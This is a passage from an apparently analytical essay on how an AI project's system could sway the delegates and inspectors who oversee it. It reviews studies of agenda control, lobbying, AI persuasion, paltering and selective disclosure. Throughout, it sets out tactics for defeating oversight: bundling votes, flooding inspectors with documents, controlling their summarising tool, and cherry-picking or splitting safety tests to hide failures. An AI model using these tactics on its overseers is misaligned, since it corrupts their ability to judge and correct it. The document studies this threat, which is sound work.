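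Economists long thought that strategic voters limited agenda control more severely when there were many options. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, argue that this depends on whether the person setting the agenda has to fix it in advance. In their example, a chair prefers policy w to x, x to y, and y to z, and z is the default. The three voters rank the policies as follows:

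| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

All three voters prefer the default z to the chair's favourite, w. If she has to announce all her proposals in advance, the best she can get is x. If she can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote, she gets w in three rounds by proposing y, then x, then w.

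The voters foresee this but cannot stop it. In the last round, a majority would always accept y in place of z, x in place of y, or w in place of x. If the voters reject y in the first round, the chair can still get from z to x in the remaining two. So the first vote is a choice between ending at w and ending at x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w, so y passes. All three voters would be better off if they could promise one another to reject everything, but voters 2 and 3 would break that promise in the last round.

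Ali and colleagues prove that the chair always gets her favourite outcome, given enough rounds, if for every other policy there is some alternative that both she and a majority prefer. This condition almost always holds when a decision has three or more dimensions, and also when proposals can include money for particular members. A chair may therefore gain by bundling a simple question with others. For example, a vote on a training run could become a vote on the run, the site of the next data centre and each country's share of the costs.

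The result also depends on a deadline. In earlier models that Ali and colleagues discuss, an agenda setter loses much of her power if the assembly can reconsider without limit. Ali and colleagues also assume that the voters and the chair know one another's preferences, which is a strong assumption for 101 delegates. Better AI would make that assumption more realistic for the chair, and it would give her a fully drafted new package within minutes of each vote, whereas a human secretariat might need weeks.

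### Questions that arrive ready-drafted

Agenda influence begins well before a vote, when overseers decide what to work on. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) starts from the puzzle that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if lobbying is mainly a way to buy votes or change minds. Vote-buying has other problems as an explanation. According to one careful analysis the paper cites, farm groups bought votes on the 1985 American farm bill with only $180 in extra contributions.

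Hall and Deardorff propose that lobbyists mostly give sympathetic legislators research, political intelligence and labour. Legislators care about more issues than they have time for, so this help lets them do more on the issues it covers without changing their preferences.

In a simple example, a delegate's staff have 40 hours to prepare for a hearing. Each question takes ten hours to research, whether it is about safety tests or jobs at the project's sites. She divides the time equally and prepares two questions on each subject. The project then offers excellent background papers on jobs, which cut the research for each jobs question to two hours. If she still spends 20 hours on each subject, she arrives with two questions on safety and ten on jobs, and most of the hearing may go to jobs. But if she wants only two questions on jobs, they now take four hours, and she has time for a third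 on safety. Free help on a harmless subject can therefore weaken scrutiny or strengthen it, depending on how she uses the time it saves.

In *What Happens After the Alarm?*, Hall and Miler (2008) tested the theory on legislators overseeing the US Environmental Protection Agency, which in 1997 was tightening its limits on smog and soot over industry opposition. They interviewed lobbyists on the issue face to face and examined their groups' records. Lobbyists concentrated on legislators who already agreed with them, and their help led those legislators to intervene more with the agency. Both business and public interest groups had this effect, but business groups had an advantage that did not come from their campaign contributions. Hall and Miler warn that a single case is not conclusive.

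In that dispute, outsiders on both sides paid for scrutiny of the agency. An AI project might have few outside critics who know enough to do the same, so the project itself would be the main source of expert help.

Model bills are the fullest form of this subsidy, because the legislator receives a finished text. In December 2014, Uber and Lyft drafted a model law on ride-hailing with the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that circulates such texts among state legislators. By 2019, 49 states had passed laws on the subject, many of which followed the model closely. Laws tended to copy the model more closely where there were more lobbyists, but this link was much weaker where legislators had plenty of staff or held public hearings. This does not prove that the drafting caused the laws, since states needed rules for a new industry anyway.

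Human lobbyists have to limit how many delegates they help, but an AI could offer every delegate a speech, a set of questions and an amendment, each in the delegate's own style. It could even help opponents of the project. A delegate who opposes the training run may still care about jobs in her region, and the AI could help her with that. However, easy drafting also makes this help less valuable, because delegates who have an independent AI can get the same work done without the project.

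Evidence on how much lobbying achieves is weak. Lerner (2020) reviewed research on the US Congress in *Informational Lobbying* and is 85% confident that giving policymakers information can shift policy, but 80% confident that well-resourced groups are generally no more likely to succeed than their opponents. If the second claim is right, large numbers of free drafts may achieve less than the theory suggests. Lerner also thinks lobbying works better on issues the public is not following, which would include many technical questions about AI.

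### More than anyone can read

An organization can also keep a subject off the agenda by giving its overseers too much to read. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) describes this danger for regulators. American agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and courts may overturn the rule if an agency ignores an important one. Commenters therefore have little reason to be brief. A well-funded industry can submit so much technical detail that officials spend their time answering it, while groups with fewer experts give up trying to follow.

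An inspectorate that must review every document it receives would have the same weakness. In the past, the project would have had to pay experts to write thousands of relevant pages. A capable AI could produce them for almost nothing, and they could be accurate and responsive to what the inspectors had asked. Inspectors could also use AI to search and summarise the material, but this helps much less if the project supplies the summarising tool, because the tool then determines which pages they see.

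### Chairs, clerks and members' own items

The project would not normally set the assembly's agenda itself, because a chair or committee decides what comes up for a vote and clerks often settle the order and wording. This is an obstacle, but it means the project also knows whom to approach. Ali and colleagues cite research showing that committee chairs in Congress have disproportionate influence, and that interest groups give more money to legislators with procedural powers. A busy clerk might welcome a draft agenda from the project's AI without realizing that the order of the items matters.

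Shor and Kistner studied every US state legislature over twelve years and found that majority parties sometimes lose votes despite formally controlling the agenda. This happens to Republican majorities about four times as often as to Democratic ones.

Members can break a proposer's monopoly if they have the right to propose items themselves. In the budget example, a delegate who proposes 100 million euros would defeat the project's request for 200 million, whatever the default. The right helps less when the majority's preferences are circular, because some new amendment can always beat the current winner and the advantage passes to whoever is allowed to propose last. Members could insist on a chance to reopen the decision, but a budget has to be final before the year begins.

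To use the right, a delegate also needs a workable text, an estimate of its cost and some idea of who will support it, often within days. Few delegates have the staff for that, so the right may go unused unless they have drafting help from outside the project.

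## Experiments on the public: how persuasive AI is

Choosing the tests and the order of votes can change an assembly's decision even if nobody is good at persuading its members. Premise 2 of the argument, by contrast, holds that the organization's AI is better at persuasion than any human. Researchers have tested AI persuasion on more than 100,000 members of the public, mostly in typed conversations about politics, and the results changed a great deal between 2024 and 2026.

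### How the experiments work

Most of the experiments follow the same design. Researchers recruit people through an online platform such as Prolific, which pays them to take part in studies. Each participant rates a statement, such as "The UK should keep the monarchy", on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns participants to groups at random. One group has a typed conversation with an AI instructed to argue for a particular side. The control group either has no conversation or chats with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again.

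Suppose both groups start with an average of 40, the persuaded group ends at 55, and the control group ends at 42. The effect is then 13 percentage points rather than 15, because answers rose by 2 points even without persuasion.

An effect of 13 points is the average shift in opinion, not the percentage of people who changed sides. A delegate who moves from 20 to 33 still votes no, while one who moves from 45 to 58 probably votes yes. Some researchers therefore report the change in the share of people who support a policy. Others give the effect in standard deviations, which measure how widely opinions spread around the average. If the standard deviation is 25 points, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations is 9 points.

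### Rough parity until 2025

In many early experiments, people read a single message instead of having a conversation. Durmus and colleagues (2024), at the AI company Anthropic, asked people for their views on claims such as "College athletes should not be paid salaries", showed them an argument written by a person or an AI, and asked again. Anthropic's best model at the time did about as well as the human writers. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) approves of measuring changes of opinion, since people are poor judges of which messages persuade. But it notes that repeat participants were far more common among those who read the human arguments, which makes the comparison less reliable.

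Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in live online debates. It was more persuasive than human opponents when it had some personal details about the participant, such as age and political leaning. Without those details, it was about as persuasive as they were. Later that year, Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies from 2023 to 2025 and found that AI was on average about as persuasive as humans. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that the seven results varied widely, mostly because of differences in the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. An average that includes old models and single messages is a poor guide to how persuasive a new model can be in conversation.

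### What makes a model more persuasive

In the largest study so far, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of that variation. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could have stopped after two exchanges and still been paid. The table gives the main gains in persuasion, in percentage points.

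| What changed | Gain |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of about the same size | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

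A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than its post-training, the later stage of training in which developers shape how it responds. Post-training made the newer GPT-4o more persuasive by a larger margin than would be expected from a hundredfold increase in computing power, based on the overall trend. GPT-4.5 was less persuasive than the newer GPT-4o, even though it probably took about five times as much computing power to train as GPT-4o. An organization with the world's largest model would therefore not automatically have the most persuasive one, but it would have the skills and equipment to make its model the most persuasive.

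The second model in the table, called a reward model, learned from about 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model chose one, a method much like the one Burtell and Woodside had warned about in 2023. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 to 9 points, matching the older GPT-4o. But an AI project could not collect 56,000 conversations with parliamentarians. It would have to train on conversations with the public, and what the model learned might not carry over to them.

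Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people worry an AI will do, made them only slightly more persuasive. None of the three methods that Hackenburg and colleagues tried added more than a point in any of their studies. Argyle (2025) also found little benefit from targeting messages to individuals. But the models in these experiments had only a participant's initial opinion, a short explanation of it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. An AI could learn much more about a parliamentarian from years of speeches and votes. The project could also use personal knowledge in ways these experiments did not test, for example to work out how sure a delegate needs to be before she votes yes.

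The two studies got different results on conversation. Argyle found that talking with an AI was not much more persuasive than reading one generic message. In the much larger British study, a conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. If the British result holds for delegates, a chatbot that answers their questions would influence them more than a written summary of about 200 words.

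The British researchers also gave the models eight sets of instructions. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best. Two methods from research on human persuasion did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive: reframing the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens at length and shares personal experiences.

The number of checkable claims the AI made seems to explain much of this. Each additional claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between versions of the AI, and 75% for commercial models. The versions that made the most claims also tended to be less accurate.

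From these results, the researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have an effect of 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6.

### AI against champions and professionals

Comparing AI systems with each other cannot show whether any of them is superhuman, so Hackenburg and colleagues ran four further experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations in all. Three covered ten British policy questions, including the state pension age and assisted suicide. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were typing to a person or an AI.

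| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues known a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

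The debaters chose the issues, and the best of them could earn a bonus of £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by about one point, which could easily be chance. The most persuasive person in the study was a coached debater with an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI.

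The debaters were 3.6 points ahead of ordinary people, and the AI led the debaters by more than that, so any natural limit of the kind sceptics expect must be above the level of human champions. The table gives little evidence of how much more persuasive AI could become, though, and a limit could still be close.

The AI had a lead because it could write more. A debater took about 95 seconds to type a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the AI was held to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it lost its lead over the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants then found its arguments weaker and felt they had learned less, but also found it more human. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it cannot show which mattered more.

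The AI's reliance on volume matters for oversight because a large organization can produce information quickly without AI. Its director can bring a folder of prepared answers and ten specialists to a hearing, where people speak several times as fast as these debaters typed. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, which they acknowledge may have slowed human persuaders who could otherwise have used prepared text. The AI therefore probably has a smaller advantage over a well-staffed director than over a lone debater, at least when the director speaks to the whole assembly. Its advantage may be larger when all 101 delegates want to ask their own questions on the same evening.

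### Is it really the number of facts?

Not every experiment finds that more facts make AI more persuasive. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested conversations in which an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. When told to be as brief as it could while still being persuasive, the AI wrote about half as many words and made a third fewer claims, 17.7 instead of 26.2 per conversation. Belief in the conspiracy theories still fell by about 14 points, if anything more than with the longer version. The effect was much weaker when the AI had to argue without evidence or reasoned counterarguments.

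These findings conflict less than they seem to. In the experiment with the debaters, the AI lost about 4 points when it made two thirds fewer claims. If equal percentage cuts in the number of claims lead to about equal losses in points, cutting a third of the claims would lose only about 1.5 points, and *Just the Facts* cannot quite rule out a loss of that size. A handful of good facts may account for most of the persuasion, with each further fact adding less. If so, a rule that the project must be brief would have to be very strict to make much difference.

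The effect of fact-heavy instructions also depends on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) used the same instructions as the British study of 707 issues. In its first experiment, they barely changed the persuasiveness of Anthropic's Claude or of Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, but GPT-4.1 raised support by only 12.7 points with them, compared with 17.1 without. Nobody can yet predict how a particular model will persuade best, so an organization would have to find out by experiment.

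### Chatbots and campaign videos

Political campaigns persuade people mostly through advertisements, and until 2025 chatbots seemed no more persuasive than those. The 2025 study by Chen and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a three-minute video in which a teacher described excellent students who could not afford college because of their immigration status. Both raised support for helping such students by about 0.35 points on a five-point scale. A second experiment compared a newer Claude model with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The chatbot was no more persuasive than the videos, and on one measure it was slightly less so.

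Chen, Kalla and Le got different results when they ran a similar experiment with 12,988 people in August 2025. Conversations with four newer models raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, while a short campaign video raised it by 13.5. The models' effects ranged from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. On the minimum wage, the models moved 13.6% of people to their side. A technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the minimum wage video, so the estimate that the video would have moved 5.9% comes from the earlier study.

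Chen, Kalla and Le attribute the change to better models, but part of it may come from better instructions. The chatbots in the 2025 study were instructed, using training materials from canvassing research, to build rapport, show vulnerability and listen. This approach is similar to deep canvassing, which did poorly in the large British study. They also wrote fewer than 300 words in a typical conversation, while the newer chatbots wrote about 600.

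A conversation also takes much longer than a one-minute video, so the comparison is a poor guide to persuasion per minute. Campaigns have to pay for voters' attention. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for traditional methods, but that chatbots would be much harder to use on large numbers of people. An AI project would have to reach only 101 delegates, so neither cost nor scale would be an obstacle.

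### From opinions to actions

To test whether AI can change what people do, as well as the opinions they report on a slider, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Participants first talked with Claude or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity from 2016 to 2023. According to the original analysis, Claude raised the average donation by 17.2 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence. A later version of the paper puts Claude's effect at more than three times that of the canvassers.

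*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) found no such effect. Participants discussed a donation with an AI adviser or with another person, or received no advice. They rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and it gave them more facts, but they donated about the same in every group. The AI was an adviser rather than a fundraiser, which may explain the difference. The result also shows that people can find an AI convincing without it changing what they do. Surveying delegates' opinions of the project's chatbot would therefore be a poor way to find out whether it had influenced them.

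In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. That prediction is still open, although the results of 2026 would refute a broader one, that AI would not beat trained humans at persuasion in general. Changing your mind about the monarchy does not harm you, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that donations are a weak test because people often give to charity of their own accord. The most anyone could lose in the fundraising experiment was £1.

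Even if the prediction is right, it is only slightly reassuring about assemblies. A delegate who votes for an unsafe training run usually suffers no more from it than anyone else, and she may please her government or bring jobs to her region. The prediction is more reassuring about inspectors. An inspector who signs a report that turns out to be wrong may lose her career, so persuading her to overlook a problem is closer to persuading her to act against her own interest.

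### How long the effect lasts

Part of the effect lasts for at least a few weeks. In the large British study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month after the conversations. In the experiment with the teacher's video, more than half of the effect remained after five weeks for both the chatbot and the video.

In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had talked with the AI, the debaters or the canvassers. Most of those who had discussed policy had done so five to ten months earlier, and the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had faded too. The researchers gave participants in the fundraising experiment another £1 and could no longer detect any effect on how much they donated.

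The fading of the persuasive effect matters more for an annual budget than for a single vote, but a yearly cycle also lets the project repeat its case. Hackenburg and colleagues say future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

One experiment spread persuasion over many conversations. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

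Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects amount to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users to sit through an openly persuasive conversation.

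If the 53 delegates who oppose the training run behaved like these participants, an open conversation with each of them would win about 11 votes, and the project needs three. Eight weeks of stealth would win about half a vote. Real delegates would surely be harder to move in a single conversation. But the stealth figure may be too low, because Kalla's chatbot could only argue its case when the subject came up, and most people probably don't ask a chatbot about economic policy very often. Delegates would open the project's chatbot to ask about the training run.

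The project would not need to hide its purpose. In *Just the Facts*, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. In the experiment with the teacher's video, it made no difference whether the chatbot introduced itself as a person or as an AI. Both results support the second half of premise 4, that overseers may notice the influence and still fail to correct for it. But people who know an AI is arguing for something may not know what it has left out.

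### From paid volunteers to overseers

Sceptics rightly point out that the researchers paid participants for their attention. Outside a study, few people would spend a quarter of an hour discussing the pension age with a machine, and this may be the main reason to expect a smaller effect on elections. It does not apply to overseers, whose job is to read documents and ask questions about them. A conscientious delegate might spend longer with the project's AI than any participant spent in the experiments with debaters.

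Overseers with firm opinions may be harder to persuade. Before the American presidential election of 2024, Lin and colleagues had voters talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris after talking with the pro-Harris bot, and Harris supporters moved a little over two points towards Trump after talking with the pro-Trump bot. These shifts are much smaller than those on policy questions, though the effects were larger in Canada and Poland. A delegate whose party has already decided how to vote may be as hard to move as an American voter with a favourite candidate. But she may never have had an opinion on whether a particular safety test is reliable, and she would then be more like a participant who had hardly thought about her view on the pension age.

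Knowledge of an issue seems to reduce the AI's advantage only a little. Its lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew a lot about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew little. However, the participants were all ordinary members of the public, and an inspector with twenty years of experience knows far more about their field than they did about the issue. The lead was also much larger among people who initially disagreed with the AI's position than among those who agreed, which is a concern for an assembly that relies on its sceptics.

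The participants also heard only one side and answered as soon as the conversation ended, whereas delegates may have staff and more time. If most of the AI's advantage comes from making more points than anyone can examine in fifteen minutes, having a week and two assistants to check them could remove much of that advantage. Delegates who first read the safety report the day before the debate would not have that protection.

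The experiments measured how much people agreed with a policy, but an inspector has to notice omissions, such as a building missing from a declaration or a thirteenth test missing from a summary. An AI might lead her to spend her two days on site in the wrong building without changing her opinion of the project, and none of these experiments would have recorded any effect.

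## Experiments on truthfulness: can AI persuade without false statements?

The AI systems in the experiments on the public made many false claims, and the most persuasive versions tended to be the least accurate. If they were persuasive because of the false claims, premise 3 is wrong and a rule against lying would remove most of the danger. If not, the organization could obey such a rule and its AI would remain almost as persuasive.

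### Did the false claims do the persuading?

In their British study of 707 political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 factual claims. GPT-4o picked out the claims, and a version of it with web search scored each one from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Two professional fact-checkers scored a sample of 198 messages, and their scores correlated with the AI's at 0.84. The claims averaged 77, and 81% scored above 50, the study's threshold for accuracy.

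Changes that made a model more persuasive usually made it less accurate. The table shows both effects in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model picks each reply (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on about 9,000 persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, possibly chance | +4.9 |

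Instructions to argue with facts also reduced accuracy. Under these instructions, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

This pattern could mean that falsehoods persuade, or that a model pushed to make many factual claims runs out of accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation. When they told a large open model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. This test is weak because the instruction barely changed the model's accuracy. Across all versions of the AI in the study, they also found no sign that false claims added to persuasion after controlling for the total number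 of claims. This comparison is better evidence, though it cannot rule out a small persuasive benefit from false claims.

The most persuasive combinations made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 15 or 16 were accurate. The average version made fewer than five accurate claims. If an organization deleted every false claim from its best persuader's conversations, they would still contain about three times as many accurate claims as the average version's.

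### Arguing for conspiracy theories

A harder test of premise 3 is whether an AI can use true statements to promote a false conclusion. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate how likely it was to be true. An AI then argued for or against the theory in a typed conversation. Three of the four experiments used a version of GPT-4o.

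| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, free to lie | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Standard, free to lie | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| Standard, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |

When the AI was allowed to lie, arguing against conspiracy theories was not clearly more persuasive on average than promoting them, although very large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued against a theory. Participants rated the AI that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative than the one that argued against them.

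A simple instruction to use only accurate arguments reduced the AI's power to promote the theories by about 60%. In about 15% of conversations, the AI failed to argue for the theory, often because it started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. In the rest, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect, or nearly 8 points, so the failures to argue account for a little under half of the loss.

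An effect of nearly 8 points is large for an AI that has to defend a falsehood with facts. Costello and colleagues found that even in the quarter of conversations with the highest average accuracy, belief in the theories rose by 11 to 12 points in the two experiments that allowed lying and by 5 points in the one that did not. They suggest that the AI stressed suspicious facts, left out context, and placed true claims side by side so that they implied something false.

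The fourth experiment used newer models, which were all allowed to invent evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly ignored its instructions and argued against the theories, so belief in them fell by 14 points. The other three models promoted them successfully. Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 16 points, and 89% of its supporting claims were false. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 23 points, with 41% of its claims false. The models differ in many other ways, but these results show no sign that making more false claims makes a model more persuasive.

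### "Is this run worth the risk?"

The accuracy rule worked as well as it did because 91% of the theories were false, which left the AI with little good evidence for them. The same rule did not detectably weaken an AI that argued against the theories, since it had plenty of accurate material. A rule against false statements therefore hinders a persuader most when the facts contradict its position.

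Both sides of a debate over whether a training run is worth the risk can cite true facts. In the assembly's case, the project's AI could accurately tell delegates that the planned system resembles earlier ones that passed twelve safety tests and caused no serious accidents, and that a delay would hold up medical research. An opponent could accurately mention the worrying thirteenth result and the difficulty of predicting how a much larger model will behave. Confirming that all these statements are true would not settle how to vote. The AI would also have no reason to change sides halfway through, as GPT-4o sometimes did. The issues in the British study were closer to this kind of question, and the AI there persuaded people with mostly accurate claims.

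Inspectors have better protection, because many of their questions have a right answer, such as whether a building appears in the declaration. But people do not always recognise a right answer when an AI argues against it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed some of them with an AI adviser. An adviser that had consistently argued for wrong answers still persuaded people 48% of the time if they never learned the right answers, and 21% of the time in experiments that revealed the answer after each conversation. Inspectors can get some of this feedback themselves by measuring and counting. Delegates who approve a training run may not find out whether their adviser was right until the system is in use, if ever.

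### A true answer to a different question

In *Artful Paltering* (2017), Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues studied paltering, their term for misleading people by making true statements rather than by keeping quiet.

In their face-to-face experiment, 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land worth at most $44 million for ordinary housing but more than $60 million for commercial use. The owners knew that the buyer ran a company that built housing. They did not know that the buyer, who was working for the researchers, planned to use this land commercially. The instructions prompted them to ask about the buyer's plans. Some buyers told the truth, some lied, and others dodged the question with true statements such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

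| Buyer's answer | Owners who thought the plan was commercial | Average lowest price they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| True but misleading | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The misleading truth lowered the price by about 85% as much as the lie did, and the difference could be due to chance. Before the owners learned the buyer's real plan, they trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally. Afterwards, they rated the honesty of the truthful buyers at 6.0 out of 7, the misleading ones at 3.0 and the liars at 2.3. Misleading overseers can therefore hurt an organization that answers to the same ones every year, but only if they find out.

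Francesca Gino, one of the paper's co-authors, was later accused of data fraud in other papers. She denies the accusations. On *Living #49*, a Many Co-Authors page about who collected the paper's data, three of her four co-authors state that she did not collect the data for this experiment, and the fourth does not know.

The owners in the experiment were young and were negotiating with strangers over a bonus of a few dollars. An experienced inspector would be more likely to notice that the buyer had not answered the question, and to ask it again. She would find it harder to notice a misleading statement about something she had not thought to ask about.

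People also seem more willing to mislead with the truth than to lie. In another experiment, Rogers and colleagues had 550 people imagine selling a car that had twice failed to start. The dishonest option was chosen by 55% when it was a lie and by 71% when it was a true but misleading remark about how well the car had started in the cold, even though the remark was less likely to sell the car. The staff of an AI project might likewise refuse to write a false safety summary but feel comfortable writing a lopsided one.

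### Twenty honest tests, six of them shown

Selecting which results to report can mislead much more than a single evasive answer. Suppose a project runs 20 independent safety tests on a system. A safe system passes each test 70% of the time, and an unsafe one passes 30% of the time. The system passes six and fails fourteen, but the project's AI tells a delegate only about the six passes.

The delegate starts with a prior of 30%, so her odds that the system is safe are 3 to 7. Each pass multiplies the odds by 7/3, and each failure multiplies them by 3/7. If she thinks the project ran only six tests, her odds become

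3/7 × (7/3)⁶ = (7/3)⁵ ≈ 69 to 1,

which is a posterior of 98.6%. If she had seen all 20 results, her odds would have been (3/7)⁹, or about 1 in 2,000.

What she should believe depends on what she knows about the selection.

| What the delegate knows | Confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the tests | 30% |
| Six passes, and she thinks there were only six tests | 98.6% |
| Six passes out of 20 tests, from a summary with room for only six results | 42% |
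| All 20 results | 0.05% |

The 42% arises because nearly every safe system would pass at least six of 20 tests, but so would 58% of unsafe ones. If the project ran 40 tests, 99% of unsafe systems would pass at least six, and she would learn almost nothing from six passes. An AI that can design and run tests with little effort makes it easier to collect enough favourable results.

The prosecutor's judge heard every result and so judged the odds correctly, but this delegate is badly wrong.

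*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) presents a computer model of the same problem with many scientists and policymakers. The scientists repeatedly test a new treatment that is slightly better than the old one. The policymakers start out sceptical of the new treatment and update their beliefs on results they get from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who shares only the genuine results that happen to favour the old treatment. In many versions of the model, the scientists correctly conclude that the new treatment is better while the policymakers become nearly certain that it is worse.

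Small studies help the propagandist most, because they more often point the wrong way by chance. If the new treatment works 55% of the time and the old one 50%, a single study of 1,000 patients has less than one chance in 1,000 of favouring the old treatment. A thousand studies of one patient each would produce about 450 failures to publicise. Splitting one large safety evaluation into hundreds of small ones would let a report's author select results in the same way.

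In the model, policymakers are harder to mislead if they listen to more scientists. But if they listen to a fixed number, adding scientists to the field often makes them easier to mislead, because it gives the propagandist more stray results to choose from. Weatherall and colleagues also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tried to be fair by always reporting one result for each side. Policymakers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than if they had seen every result. A parliamentary clerk who summarised one favourable and one unfavourable safety test for every system would have a similar effect.

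The policymakers in the model are naive, because they treat the propagandist's results as if nobody had selected them. Real people do somewhat better. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested 414 students in pairs. The sender saw up to 50 balls drawn from one of two urns and could show the receiver one or three of them. The receiver had to judge which urn they came from, and the sender earned more if the receiver thought it was the good one. Most senders showed their best balls. Receivers grew more sceptical when the sender had more balls to choose from, but not sceptical enough.

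These receivers knew how many balls the sender had, but a delegate may not know how many tests a project ran. A minority of senders held back their best balls when the urn was bad, apparently because they disliked deceiving people. An AI trained only to persuade would not hold back favorable evidence for that reason.

*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that overseers can spot selection by noticing that the evidence looks too good. If the receiver cannot tell how much data exists, the sender's best strategy is roughly to claim a better state of affairs than the real one and show the mix of results that claim would lead people to expect. In the example of the 20 tests, the project could show the six passes and two of the failures, which is close to what eight tests of a safe system would normally produce. A delegate who thought there were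 only eight tests would still be 93% sure that the system was safe, and would probably think the project had been candid about its failures.

### What a ban on false statements would change

A ban on lying would be most useful when overseers ask direct questions. If a delegate asks whether the system failed any tests, an AI that isn't allowed to lie has to admit any failures or visibly avoid the question. The ban works much better if overseers treat an evasive answer as a refusal, which the landowners in the negotiation experiment mostly failed to do.

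It would also make it harder to defend false claims, such as a claim that the declaration lists every building. But it would not greatly reduce the number of claims the AI makes. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o made about 12 relevant, checkable claims per conversation under the accuracy rule, almost as many as without it.

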